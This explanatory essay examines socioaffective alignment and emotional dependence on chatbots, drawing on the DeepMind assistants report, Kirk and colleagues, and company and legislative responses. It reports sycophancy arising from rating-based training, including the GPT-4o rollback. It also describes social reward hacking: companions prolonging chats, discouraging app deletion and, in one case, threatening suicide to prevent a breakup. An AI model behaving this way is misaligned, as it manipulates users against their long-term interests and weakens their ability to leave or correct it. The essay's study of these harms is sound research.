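# Socioaffective alignment and emotional reliance on AI

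## AI alignment and how people become attached to AI

Many people now use chatbots and other conversational AI systems for advice, company and comfort as well as practical help. Some come to rely on them heavily, where reliance means regularly turning to an AI system for help, advice or support, whether or not this does harm. A company can treat heavy reliance as a matter of product safety and add a safeguard around the model, such as a break reminder or a time limit. Some researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment think a person's reliance on a chatbot can be a sign that the chatbot has the wrong goal, which a reminder would not change.

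Two texts set out this view. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 19 April 2024) surveys the moral and social questions raised by AI assistants, which are AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language and plan and carry out tasks for a user. Most of the report's 57 authors were at Google DeepMind or Google Research. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) covers one part of that subject, the relationship between a single user and a single system. Hannah Rose Kirk, of the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), wrote it with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Chris Summerfield, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale. The paper appeared online on 4 February 2025 and in Springer Nature's *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* that May. Because Gabriel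 is also the lead author of the DeepMind report, agreement between the two texts is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected authors would be.

Both texts are conceptual and report no experiments of their own. Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They use what is known about the technology, its users and its social setting to reason about systems that often do not exist yet. They describe many of their claims as empirical conjectures and invite other researchers to test them.

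### Alignment and training on human ratings

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what it ought to do. This definition doesn't specify whose goals or values determine what the system ought to do. Gabriel and colleagues list the usual candidates: the user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are what people appear to want, judged from their choices, clicks and ratings. Developers rely on them because they are easy to collect. Gabriel and colleagues object that a preference can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by the available options), so someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice on reflection.

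Kirk and colleagues divide the ordinary alignment process into a reward function, which is the goal that developers train a system to pursue, and a reward signal, which is the feedback on how well the system is doing. "Goal" here means the standard towards which training pushes the system's behaviour, and does not imply that a chatbot wants anything.

For chatbots, much of the feedback comes from people rating replies. Suppose a user writes that she has quarrelled with her sister and would rather talk to the chatbot than ring her. The model generates two replies. Reply A tells her that she has every right to be angry and that the chatbot will always be there for her. Reply B is also sympathetic, but asks what she would want her sister to hear if she did ring. A human rater then picks one.

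Developers collect a large number of such choices and fit a scoring rule to them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which every reply has a score *r* and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Fitting the rule means adjusting the scores until such predictions match the raters' actual choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the resulting reward model can then give new text a single number for its quality. In the next stage, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model now serves as the reward function,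 and each score is a reward signal.

The rater in this example never learns whether the user rang her sister. If raters mildly prefer replies like A, training will make such replies more common, even though nobody at the company decided to steer people away from their families. Any reliance those replies caused would result from the training goal. But suppose that raters preferred B, and that the user came back every evening because the questions helped her. She would rely on the chatbot just as much, but her reliance would not be evidence of a wrong goal. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what the training rewarded and what the replies did for the user, not just how many hours she spent on the chatbot.

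Something close to the first case happened in April 2025. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial before the launch liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. In its first statement, preserved in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and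 had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the risks but gave no measurement of it. The episode therefore shows that ratings can pull a model towards pleasing people, but not whether those people grew dependent on it. Sycophancy remains a problem. In Anthropic figures that Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, its model Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

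### ELIZA and the social response to computers

Ratings explain how a chatbot might come to produce replies that invite attachment, but not why a person would become attached to a program at all. Discussions of that question usually start with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. In an example that Smithsonian Magazine takes from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, "I am blah" becomes "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" means.

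Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it herself, she asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024) reprint two versions of the story, from 1967 and 1976, and both include these details. By 1976 Weizenbaum saw in it "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers have often confused the secretary with the "young lady" in ELIZA's famous sample dialogue, which Weizenbaum appears to have tidied up for print. Berry and Ciston wondered for a time whether the women were composites, but in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name.

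Kirk and colleagues cite the story as a demonstration that even basic rules can evoke human attachment. The story seems a little too weak to support that claim, since it is one man's recollection of a few minutes, and a person may want privacy from her employer without feeling anything for the machine. It does show that she treated the exchange as private, as people treat a conversation, even though she knew perfectly well that she was talking to a machine.

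Experiments in the 1990s gave stronger evidence for this. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others developed the theory that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. Participants were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured a computer on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that they did so even when they denied that a computer deserved such treatment. It took very little to trigger these responses. In the experiment behind *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, experienced computer users found a computer's praise of others more valid than its praise of itself, and they treated different voices as different agents.

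Kirk and colleagues draw two conditions from this work. The machine must give social cues, such as greetings, jokes or facial expressions. People must also perceive it as having agency, meaning that they see it as a source of communication rather than a channel for someone else's. These conditions explain why heavy use alone does not produce a social bond. People in the UK spend nearly five hours a day on their mobile phones, but the phone only carries messages between people. A social media recommendation system may hold a lot of data about its users, yet most of them feel no closeness to it. A chatbot meets both conditions because it writes fluent language and developers can train or prompt it to keep a stable character.

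Kirk and colleagues add that researchers have validated these theories "on multiple occasions", but the evidence is mixed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness study and found that participants did not review a desktop computer's performance more kindly for the computer's sake. Heyselaar suggests that the effect holds only while a technology is new. In *One size fits all?*, a study of robots, participants also acted less prosocially towards robots than people do towards one another. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that the theory will hold for chatbots, which are still new and give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. If Heyselaar is right, the automatic social response to chatbots may fade as people get used to them. It is unclear whether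 an attachment built up over months would fade too, since most of the experiments, as Kirk and colleagues point out, lasted a single session.

### From an interaction to a relationship

To extend their account from a single session to a lasting bond, Kirk and colleagues take three features from the psychology of human relationships. Interdependence means each party's actions affect the other's outcomes. Irreplaceability means the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place. Continuity means the interactions form a series in which past ones influence later ones. A search engine has little of any of these. Most chatbots in early 2025 also had little, because they typically started each conversation from nothing and remembered little about the user.

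The paper predicted that two trends would change that. The first was personalisation, the adaptation of a system to one user. A chatbot that recalls earlier conversations gives the user continuity, and the more it learns about her, the harder it is to replace, even with a fresh copy of the same model. Because she and the chatbot influence what the other says next, she may also come to see the two of them as interdependent. The second trend was agency, the capacity to carry out tasks on the user's behalf. Someone whose assistant also manages her calendar and correspondence depends on it for more than conversation. The prediction about personalisation has held up. *The User-In-Context Framework*, from July 2026, already treats chatbots as personalised systems that carry information over from one session to the next.

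Kirk and colleagues argue that the user's perception of being in a relationship gives the interaction its significance, and that whether the AI "feels" the same is largely irrelevant. They cite research on one-sided human bonds, including parasocial ones such as a viewer's sense of friendship with a television presenter, which affect people's behaviour and well-being even though nobody returns them. The argument is sound as an account of how a chatbot affects a user's choices and state of mind, because the user's beliefs and feelings are among the causes and the explanation need not refer to the machine's inner life. It does not show that the user's perception is accurate, or that a user with an accurate view of the machine would be safe from attachment.

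### Anthropomorphism and its harms

Chapter 10 of the DeepMind report discusses why people anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits, feelings or intentions to things that are not human. Gabriel and colleagues follow a psychological account in which this is largely involuntary. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things that behave a little like humans. The need for company also makes people more likely to anthropomorphise. In one experiment the chapter cites, participants whom the researchers had reminded of their own loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human.

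Some of the cues that make an AI seem human are deliberate, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon. Others come from training. Models learn from text that people wrote about their own lives, and the report cites an analysis in which about a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained remarks that would make an AI sound human, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Further training meant to make a model helpful or harmless can add such cues unintentionally. This matters for the question of goals because a trained habit of professing affection is part of how the model behaves, and is harder to remove than an icon.

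The authors think the harm from human-like features usually comes through users' trust and emotional attachment rather than from the features alone, and they describe five near-term forms of it. Users may disclose things they would normally tell only a close friend, and lose control of the information. They may give the system, and so the company behind it, too much influence over their beliefs and decisions, which makes them easier to manipulate. They may over-rely on it in a mental health crisis, or for medical or legal advice, where one bad answer can do serious damage. They may feel betrayed when a supposed friend produces nonsense or turns cold. After the makers of Replika, an app that offers AI companions, added safety mechanisms that made the companions less warm, users said they were heartbroken and compared it to losing a loved one. Finally, some users come to feel responsible for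 the AI's well-being, feel guilty when they neglect it, and compulsively check on it. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) attributes this last response to design, arguing that developers build social AI to evoke moral reactions.

Much of the evidence here comes from users' own reports, which can show that these things happen but not how often. The chapter's best-supported remedy is for AI systems to always disclose that they are AI. It cites a study in which labelling health messages as AI-generated made readers less willing to endorse them. But that study concerns persuasion, and disclosure probably does less to prevent attachment, since Weizenbaum's secretary became attached even though she knew she was talking to a program.

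The chapter's long-term harms depend on human-like assistants spreading through society. People might come to prefer easy exchanges with AI to the effort of dealing with one another. Assistants that always agree might leave their users in separate worlds of belief, no longer trying to understand anyone else's. People might also end up widely dissatisfied, because a machine cannot return what they give it, and the line between human and human-like might blur. Gabriel and colleagues call these risks "hypothetical" and accept that the risks alone cannot guide AI development, but they think precaution requires taking them seriously. Part of the worry depends on habits carrying over from AI to people, and the report offers some studies of children as evidence. In 2025, *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* described the effect of people's behaviour towards AI assistants on their dealings with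 real people as still unclear. For now, a case for treating attachment as a failure of alignment has to rest on the near-term harms.

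## Which kinds of dependence the Google DeepMind report counts as misalignment

Whether a harmful attachment is also a failure of alignment depends on the definition of alignment, and Chapter 5 of the DeepMind report uses a very broad one. Gabriel and colleagues describe a relationship between four parties (the AI agent, the user, the developer and society), whereas researchers have often asked whether an AI system does what one person or group wants. They consider an assistant aligned if it meets the moral claims of the people involved and does not disproportionately favour one party at another's expense.

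### Eight ways of failing

The chapter lists eight ways in which an assistant can be misaligned:

1. It favours the AI agent over the user, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the agent's goals.
2. It favours the AI agent over society, for instance by manipulating the user in a way that spreads misinformation.
3. It favours the user over society, for instance by helping the user to dominate other people.
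4. It favours the developer over the user, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals.
5. It favours the developer over society, for instance by undermining valuable institutions while the developer profits.
6. It favours society over the user, for instance by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective goal such as national security.
7. It harms the user and benefits nobody, for instance by breaking down.
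8. It harms society and benefits nobody, for instance by treating people unfairly.

Gabriel and colleagues count an assistant built to keep people hooked as misaligned because it favours the developer over the user. They think this is especially likely where a company makes money by locking people in to its own assistant, and they use the term "cultivated dependence". They also count "cognitive deskilling", a gradual loss of skill, as misalignment, even though it may benefit nobody. For example, someone who lets an assistant write every difficult message may eventually find that she can't write one herself. A developer's good intentions therefore don't guarantee that its assistant is aligned.

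The report's list of misalignments deliberately leaves out assistants that favour the user over the developer. Its example is strong privacy protection, which users like but which deprives the company of valuable data. The report treats this as a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that lost a lonely subscriber by helping her make friends.

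Protecting people from dependence can also lead to misalignment. On the report's account, a chatbot is misaligned if it unduly limits its users' freedom for a collective goal. This might happen if a government, hoping to revive community life, made chatbots refuse all personal conversation with adults.

This account has two weaknesses as a test. First, it depends heavily on the word "disproportionately". The authors think intuition will often be enough to spot a disproportion, but that hard cases need principles a society has endorsed through fair deliberation. Second, it counts a breakdown that hurts the user as misalignment, so almost any harmful product defect is an alignment failure. Calling dependence "misalignment" in this sense therefore doesn't show that the assistant's training goal is at fault.

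### Preferences and well-being

Chapter 6 gives further reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. A person's preferences may contradict one another, and some users have no strong preferences or lack the words for them. A system that learns only from revealed preferences also has no access to ideal preferences, the ones a person would have if she were fully informed and had time to think. It may instead satisfy short-term wants, particularly when a company earns more from products people like than from products that do them good.

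The 2024 conference paper *The Code That Binds Us* calls revealed preferences a "remote proxy" for the needs and goals that people care about more deeply. Its six authors, including Manzini and Keeling, also wrote the report's chapter on relationships.

The right replacement for them depends on what well-being is. Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every evening. He enjoys it and rates its replies highly, and he has stopped going to his weekly chess club. Chapter 6 describes three theories of well-being, which lead to different conclusions about his situation.

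Hedonism equates well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. If his evenings are now happier than they were at the club, and this doesn't lead to greater misery later, the companion is good for him. Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one wants, so the answer depends on which wants count. His present choices favour the companion. But if on reflection he would rather have friends who noticed when he was ill, the companion is failing him even though he keeps choosing it. If he would still choose the companion, most desire theorists would not object. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them. On these theories, he has lost something even if he is content and would make the same choice again.

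Each theory of well-being has problems. Hedonism leaves out goods other than pleasure, such as meaningful accomplishment. Desire theories do not easily explain why pleasant surprises are good for people, such as a friendship someone never thought to want. Objective list theories need an account of who writes the list and whether anyone may use it to overrule a person's own judgment. Gabriel and colleagues do not choose between the theories, but ask developers to be open about which idea of well-being they are using.

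The Google DeepMind report also takes no position on whether assistants should improve people's well-being or only avoid harming it. The difference matters if the widower had already given up chess before he downloaded the app. A companion that left him no worse off would meet the weaker standard, but it would not meet the stronger one if it could have helped him start playing again.

Whichever standard a developer adopts, it needs something to measure. One existing index records how much of their time people spend in an unpleasant state, but the companion might improve the widower's score while his friendships lapsed. Finding that heavy users of companions are lonelier than other people would not show that companions cause loneliness, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. The report therefore recommends experiments. It also cites a study in which people succeeded as often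 with deliberately degraded versions of a search system as with the original because they had learned to work around the faults, which means that users' good results can hide a poor system.

### Four values for a relationship with an assistant

Chapter 11 sets only a minimum standard for relationships with AI, because people reasonably disagree about what a good one would be. It describes what would make such a relationship inappropriate and leaves the rest to the user. The chapter takes four values from the ethics of human relationships and matches a risk to each.

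| Value | What it asks of a relationship | Matching risk | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens should not consistently outweigh its benefits | Direct emotional or physical harm | Test models for toxic replies and bad advice; monitor the effects on users |
| Flourishing | It should leave people room to grow into who they want to be | Fewer opportunities for personal growth | Study how far to personalise assistants, whether to monitor time spent, and whether to serve short-term wants or long-term interests |
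| Autonomy | People should be able to act on their own motives and give informed, voluntary consent | Exploitation of emotional dependence | Do not design assistants to create dependence; test for it; seek meaningful consent |
| Care | Each party should attend to the other's needs | Material dependence without a commitment to the user's needs | Reduce the harm if a service ends; involve users and relevant experts |

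The examples of direct harm have little to do with dependence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users, and a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. But people may be more willing to follow bad advice from an assistant they regard as a trusted friend.

Manzini and colleagues connect the risk to flourishing directly to alignment, because it arises when developers aim at what users want now and neglect what would help them over time. One Replika user said she liked her companion because "a robot has no bad updates" and she was in control. Gabriel and colleagues worry about such "frictionless" relationships, because a person whom nobody contradicts has less reason to question her own assumptions. Developers can cause this deliberately by optimising for engagement, or accidentally by training a sycophantic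 model. Manzini and colleagues also worry that people who want an assistant for self-improvement may find nobody has built one, though they do not think everyone must use an assistant that way. The argument relies largely on virtue ethics, and the chapter offers little evidence of how often agreeable chatbots hinder users' growth.

### Emotional and material dependence

Emotional attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy. The Google DeepMind report calls it emotional dependence when the user finds it hard or even impossible to part with the technology. The report's main objection is that someone could exploit this dependence. A user who can't bear to lose her companion may hand over private data or accept opinions she would otherwise have questioned. People exploit one another this way too, but the person exploited can usually respond with anger, disappointment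 or a loss of trust. These reactions can't hurt an assistant, because it has no feelings. The dependence can also develop without anyone intending it, because people anthropomorphise largely involuntarily.

A person can be materially dependent on an AI assistant without feeling any affection for it. In the report's example, a visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help him get around the city, because his AI assistant already does so. If the company then discontinues the assistant, he has neither the assistant nor the programme to help him.

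Replika users seem to have experienced both emotional and material dependence when the app's maker, Luka, removed some of the companions' features in early 2023. The heartbreak they described suggests emotional dependence. Gabriel and colleagues also discuss the case under material dependence, because they count love and companionship among the core human needs that a service can meet. This stretches the word "material", since the harm from losing a companion is mostly emotional. For someone with no other company, the two kinds of dependence may be impossible to separate.

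The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce emotional dependence by changing how the assistant behaves towards the user, while material dependence calls for a commitment about what happens when the service changes or ends. A navigation assistant with an excellent training goal could still leave a blind user stranded if its maker went bankrupt, so this kind of failure is misalignment only in the report's broad, four-party sense. The remedies can also conflict, because making a companion less seductive may be right in the long run, but users who already depend on it will experience the change as a loss. On the report's view of care, the developer then has a duty to make that loss easier to bear.

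### Product safeguards and training goals

Many of Gabriel and colleagues' recommendations are either product safeguards or changes to training, though they do not group them this way themselves. The product safeguards include pop-up notices for adults after long use, time limits that parents can set for children, and consent procedures, all of which leave the model's goal unchanged. A developer would normally have to change the training to make an assistant serve long-term interests, to stop it from telling users that it missed them, or to give it a therapist's mixture of friendliness and emotional distance.

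Some recommendations belong to neither group. Testing for emotional dependence changes nothing until the developer acts on the results, and promising to support users when a service closes is a business commitment.

The report is tentative about both kinds of remedy. It leaves pop-up notices to further research, along with the question of whether assistants should follow users' inferred preferences or their long-term interests. Its firmest demand is that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence. That rule would not cover a chatbot that learned from its raters' choices to invite attachment, so the report adds that developers should test for dependence and reduce the risk even where nobody intended it.

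### What companies have done

OpenAI has used both kinds of measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said that from 4 August 2025 people in long ChatGPT sessions would see a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, which they could dismiss by choosing "Keep chatting". This is a product safeguard of the sort the DeepMind report had raised. OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This is a change to training, but OpenAI gave no details. It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but it also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The widower would also return daily, so that figure cannot distinguish useful help from dependence.

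In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described how the company trained its default model to encourage real-world relationships. If a user says that she prefers talking to AI, the model should reply kindly, explain that it is there to add to what people give her, and ask what makes talking to it easier. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in such conversations.

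OpenAI also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for future models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model grades the replies by checking for content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. The test measures what the chatbot writes, so a good score is only indirect evidence that users are less dependent. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, because the clinicians OpenAI consulted on sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

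Anthropic has gone further in writing down a goal. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have, defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person is happy never to learn to write it, but may not be if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and warns it against being paternalistic.

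The phrase "endorse on reflection" is close to the ideal preferences of Chapter 6, so Anthropic has in effect adopted a version of the desire theory, at least for reliance. This standard is meant for training. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The standard describes Anthropic's aim, and we would need separate evidence to know how often Claude meets it.

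### What lawmakers have done

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), consists almost entirely of product safeguards. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft came closer to the training goal, with a clause against giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final law has no such clause.

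Later laws have gone beyond reminders. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 US states had passed by September 2026, nine of which take effect in 2027. Ten of the 12 give minors extra protection, generally including reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from asking adults for help. ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that New York enacted a further ban on certain chatbot behaviours with children on 28 October. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the ban restricts 12 categories of features for under-18s, including simulated emotions and flattery.

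The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would similarly require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would cover general chatbots as well as companions. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

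These newer rules govern a chatbot's behaviour and let the company choose how to comply. It could retrain the model or filter its replies. Filtering would be a product safeguard, and the underlying model would still produce the replies that the filter had to catch. Material dependence has received much less attention. Senate Bill 243 gives operators no duties towards users when a service ends, and the four common principles that Tobey and colleagues found in the state laws include no such duty.

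Some critics think lawmakers are already restricting too much. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans failed to protect children on social media and could now cut them off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards that target documented harms. New York's law also affects adults. Brinsa notes that every user gets the children's version until proven an adult, so an adult who wants a warmer chatbot must prove her age or do without. If that burden is out of proportion to the protection it gives children, it is an example of favouring society at the user's expense, one of the eight failures the DeepMind report lists.

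## Why a relationship with an AI makes alignment harder

If a company trains its chatbot to support only the kinds of reliance that users would endorse on reflection, long use of the chatbot may itself change what they endorse. Kirk and colleagues built their paper around this problem. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with a user's goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life change each other.

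Kirk and colleagues contrast socioaffective alignment with the sociotechnical view, which covers how institutions, markets and historical inequalities shape AI systems and how those systems shape society in turn. Researchers taking the sociotechnical view of a companion app might ask whose ratings trained the model, which groups it serves badly and who has the power to change it. Researchers taking the socioaffective view would follow one subscriber and ask whether she wants the same things from the app in December as in January and, if not, whether the app caused the change. The sociotechnical view deals mostly with conflicts between people, and the socioaffective view with conflicts between one person's own goals. Kirk and colleagues think AI safety needs both, just as aviation safety has to consider the pilot's workload and judgement as well as the airline's organisation.

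### The moving target

Standard alignment methods assume that a user's goals are stable, exist before she meets the system, and are not affected by it. Kirk and colleagues argue that a sustained relationship undermines this assumption because it can change both what the user wants and how she judges the system. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and she may feel indebted to a companion or want to please it. The developer is then trying to align the system with goals that keep changing, and good ratings no longer show that it is aligned with the goals she started with.

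In a hypothetical example, a user tries a chatbot in a flattering style and a candid style, and rates each out of ten. She then uses one style for a month and rates both again.

| When she rates them | Flattering style | Candid style |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 6 |
| After a month of flattery | 8 | 3 |
| After a month of candour | 5 | 8 |

Whichever style she gets, by the end of the month she prefers it and rates it an 8. The developer can't choose between the styles by asking which one satisfies her preferences, because the choice determines what she will prefer. Her first ratings favour flattery, but it is not obvious why a newcomer's opinion should count for more than that of someone with a month's experience.

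The ratings also don't show why she changed. Her rating for candour might fall from 6 to 3 because her goals have changed and she now cares more about comfort than accuracy. Or her judgement might have changed, so that she values accuracy as much as before but now hears disagreement as unkindness.

The argument is logically sound, but how much it matters depends on how much real users change. Kirk and colleagues rely here on studies of advice between people, and say that surprisingly few empirical studies have examined AI's influence on preferences.

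### Preferences that an AI system can influence

The paper takes much of this argument from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who gave it a mathematical form. In the usual model of a trained system, the system acts, its situation changes, and a fixed rule determines its reward. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state:

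$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This expression gives the probability of each new situation *s* and cognitive state *θ* after the system takes action *a*. The same action can now earn different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it. The flattery example is "normatively ambiguous," Carroll and colleagues' term for a case in which no way of behaving is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

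In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but, once he believes, rates each further exposure at +100. If the system's goal is to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each exposure, converting him produces a net gain from the third exposure onwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find flaws in all of them. Using a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in or harm the person. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, so a system that acted on his original wish would make him miserable. Using his final preferences lets the system influence him in any way that leaves him satisfied. Carroll and colleagues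 think ordinary training on human ratings resembles this second approach, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them.

Their most cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Suppose the only choices in the invented example are constant flattery, constant candour and no chatbot. The user would always rate having no chatbot at 6. Flattery fails because she would rate it at 5 after a month of candour, and candour fails because she would rate it at 3 after a month of flattery, so only having no chatbot passes. If she would always rate having no chatbot at 4 instead, flattery passes and candour still fails, so the rule would choose flattery. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction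 in real situations.

These problems can arise even if a chatbot is trained on single replies and doesn't plan a month ahead. Training would favour flattery because it earns a reward of 7 rather than 6, and the change in the user would be a side effect. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people, such as the incentive to convert Bob, since converting him is rewarded only after three steps. But it leaves others in place, such as the incentive to use clickbait, which earns its reward at once and loses the user's trust later.

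### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI system using social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that raise its short-term score but harm the user's long-term well-being. The score might be the length of conversations, the amount of personal information the user discloses, or the user's ratings. The researchers worry most about unintended cases, because people can at least learn to guard against deliberate manipulation.

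The paper's main example is sycophancy. Much of its evidence that sycophancy is harmful comes from flattery between people, such as a link between overpraising children and narcissism, so it supports the claim only indirectly. Not all flattery counts as social reward hacking. Flattery that a user rates 7 on the first day exploits a taste she already has. It becomes social reward hacking if it also lowers her opinion of candour, so that she rates further flattery even higher, and leaves her worse off in the long run.

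Emotional appeals against leaving are a clearer case. Kirk and colleagues mention Replika chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Companions coaxed users into talking for longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online. Chat excerpts also can't show whether a company designed the behaviour or it emerged from training.

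*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that such appeals might work because a user who leaves both gives up a source of comfort and abandons a figure that seems to need her. The paper predicts that the appeals will prolong conversations more for users who are already more attached. Researchers could test this by varying how personal a companion is.

### The comparison with corrigibility

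Kirk and colleagues say that emotional tactics of this kind violate corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. They add that a system optimised to arouse strong emotions can effectively prevent its own termination even without pleading. As evidence, they cite the heartbreak and grief of users whose AI companions changed or disappeared.

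The comparison with an AI that resists shutdown works fairly well for a companion that pleads with users to stay. Its replies make people less likely to stop using it, whether or not it wants to survive. But the person leaving is a customer, and the company can still switch the system off.

When users grieve over a change to an AI companion, their grief doesn't mean that the companion resisted it. The heartbroken Replika users were mourning a change that the company had already made. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that providers can rewrite or discontinue a companion whenever they like, and that current systems cannot resist.

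A weaker connection does hold. If enough people are attached to a model, its maker may hesitate to withdraw it, which would matter a great deal if the model proved dangerous. But the problem in that case is people's reluctance to shut the model down, and even a perfectly corrigible system could cause it.

### Three dilemmas for the user

Kirk and colleagues argue that social reward hacking arises because developers have not settled which of a user's goals a system should serve. They describe three dilemmas any answer must address, and connect each to one of the needs that Basic Psychological Needs Theory treats as essential to well-being: competence, autonomy and relatedness.

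#### Present and future selves

Competence is the experience of mastering something, including the ability to change one's own behaviour and circumstances. Deskilling is one way that serving a person's present self can harm their future self. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Obeying would break the earlier agreement, but refusing would override her present wishes. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she was content.

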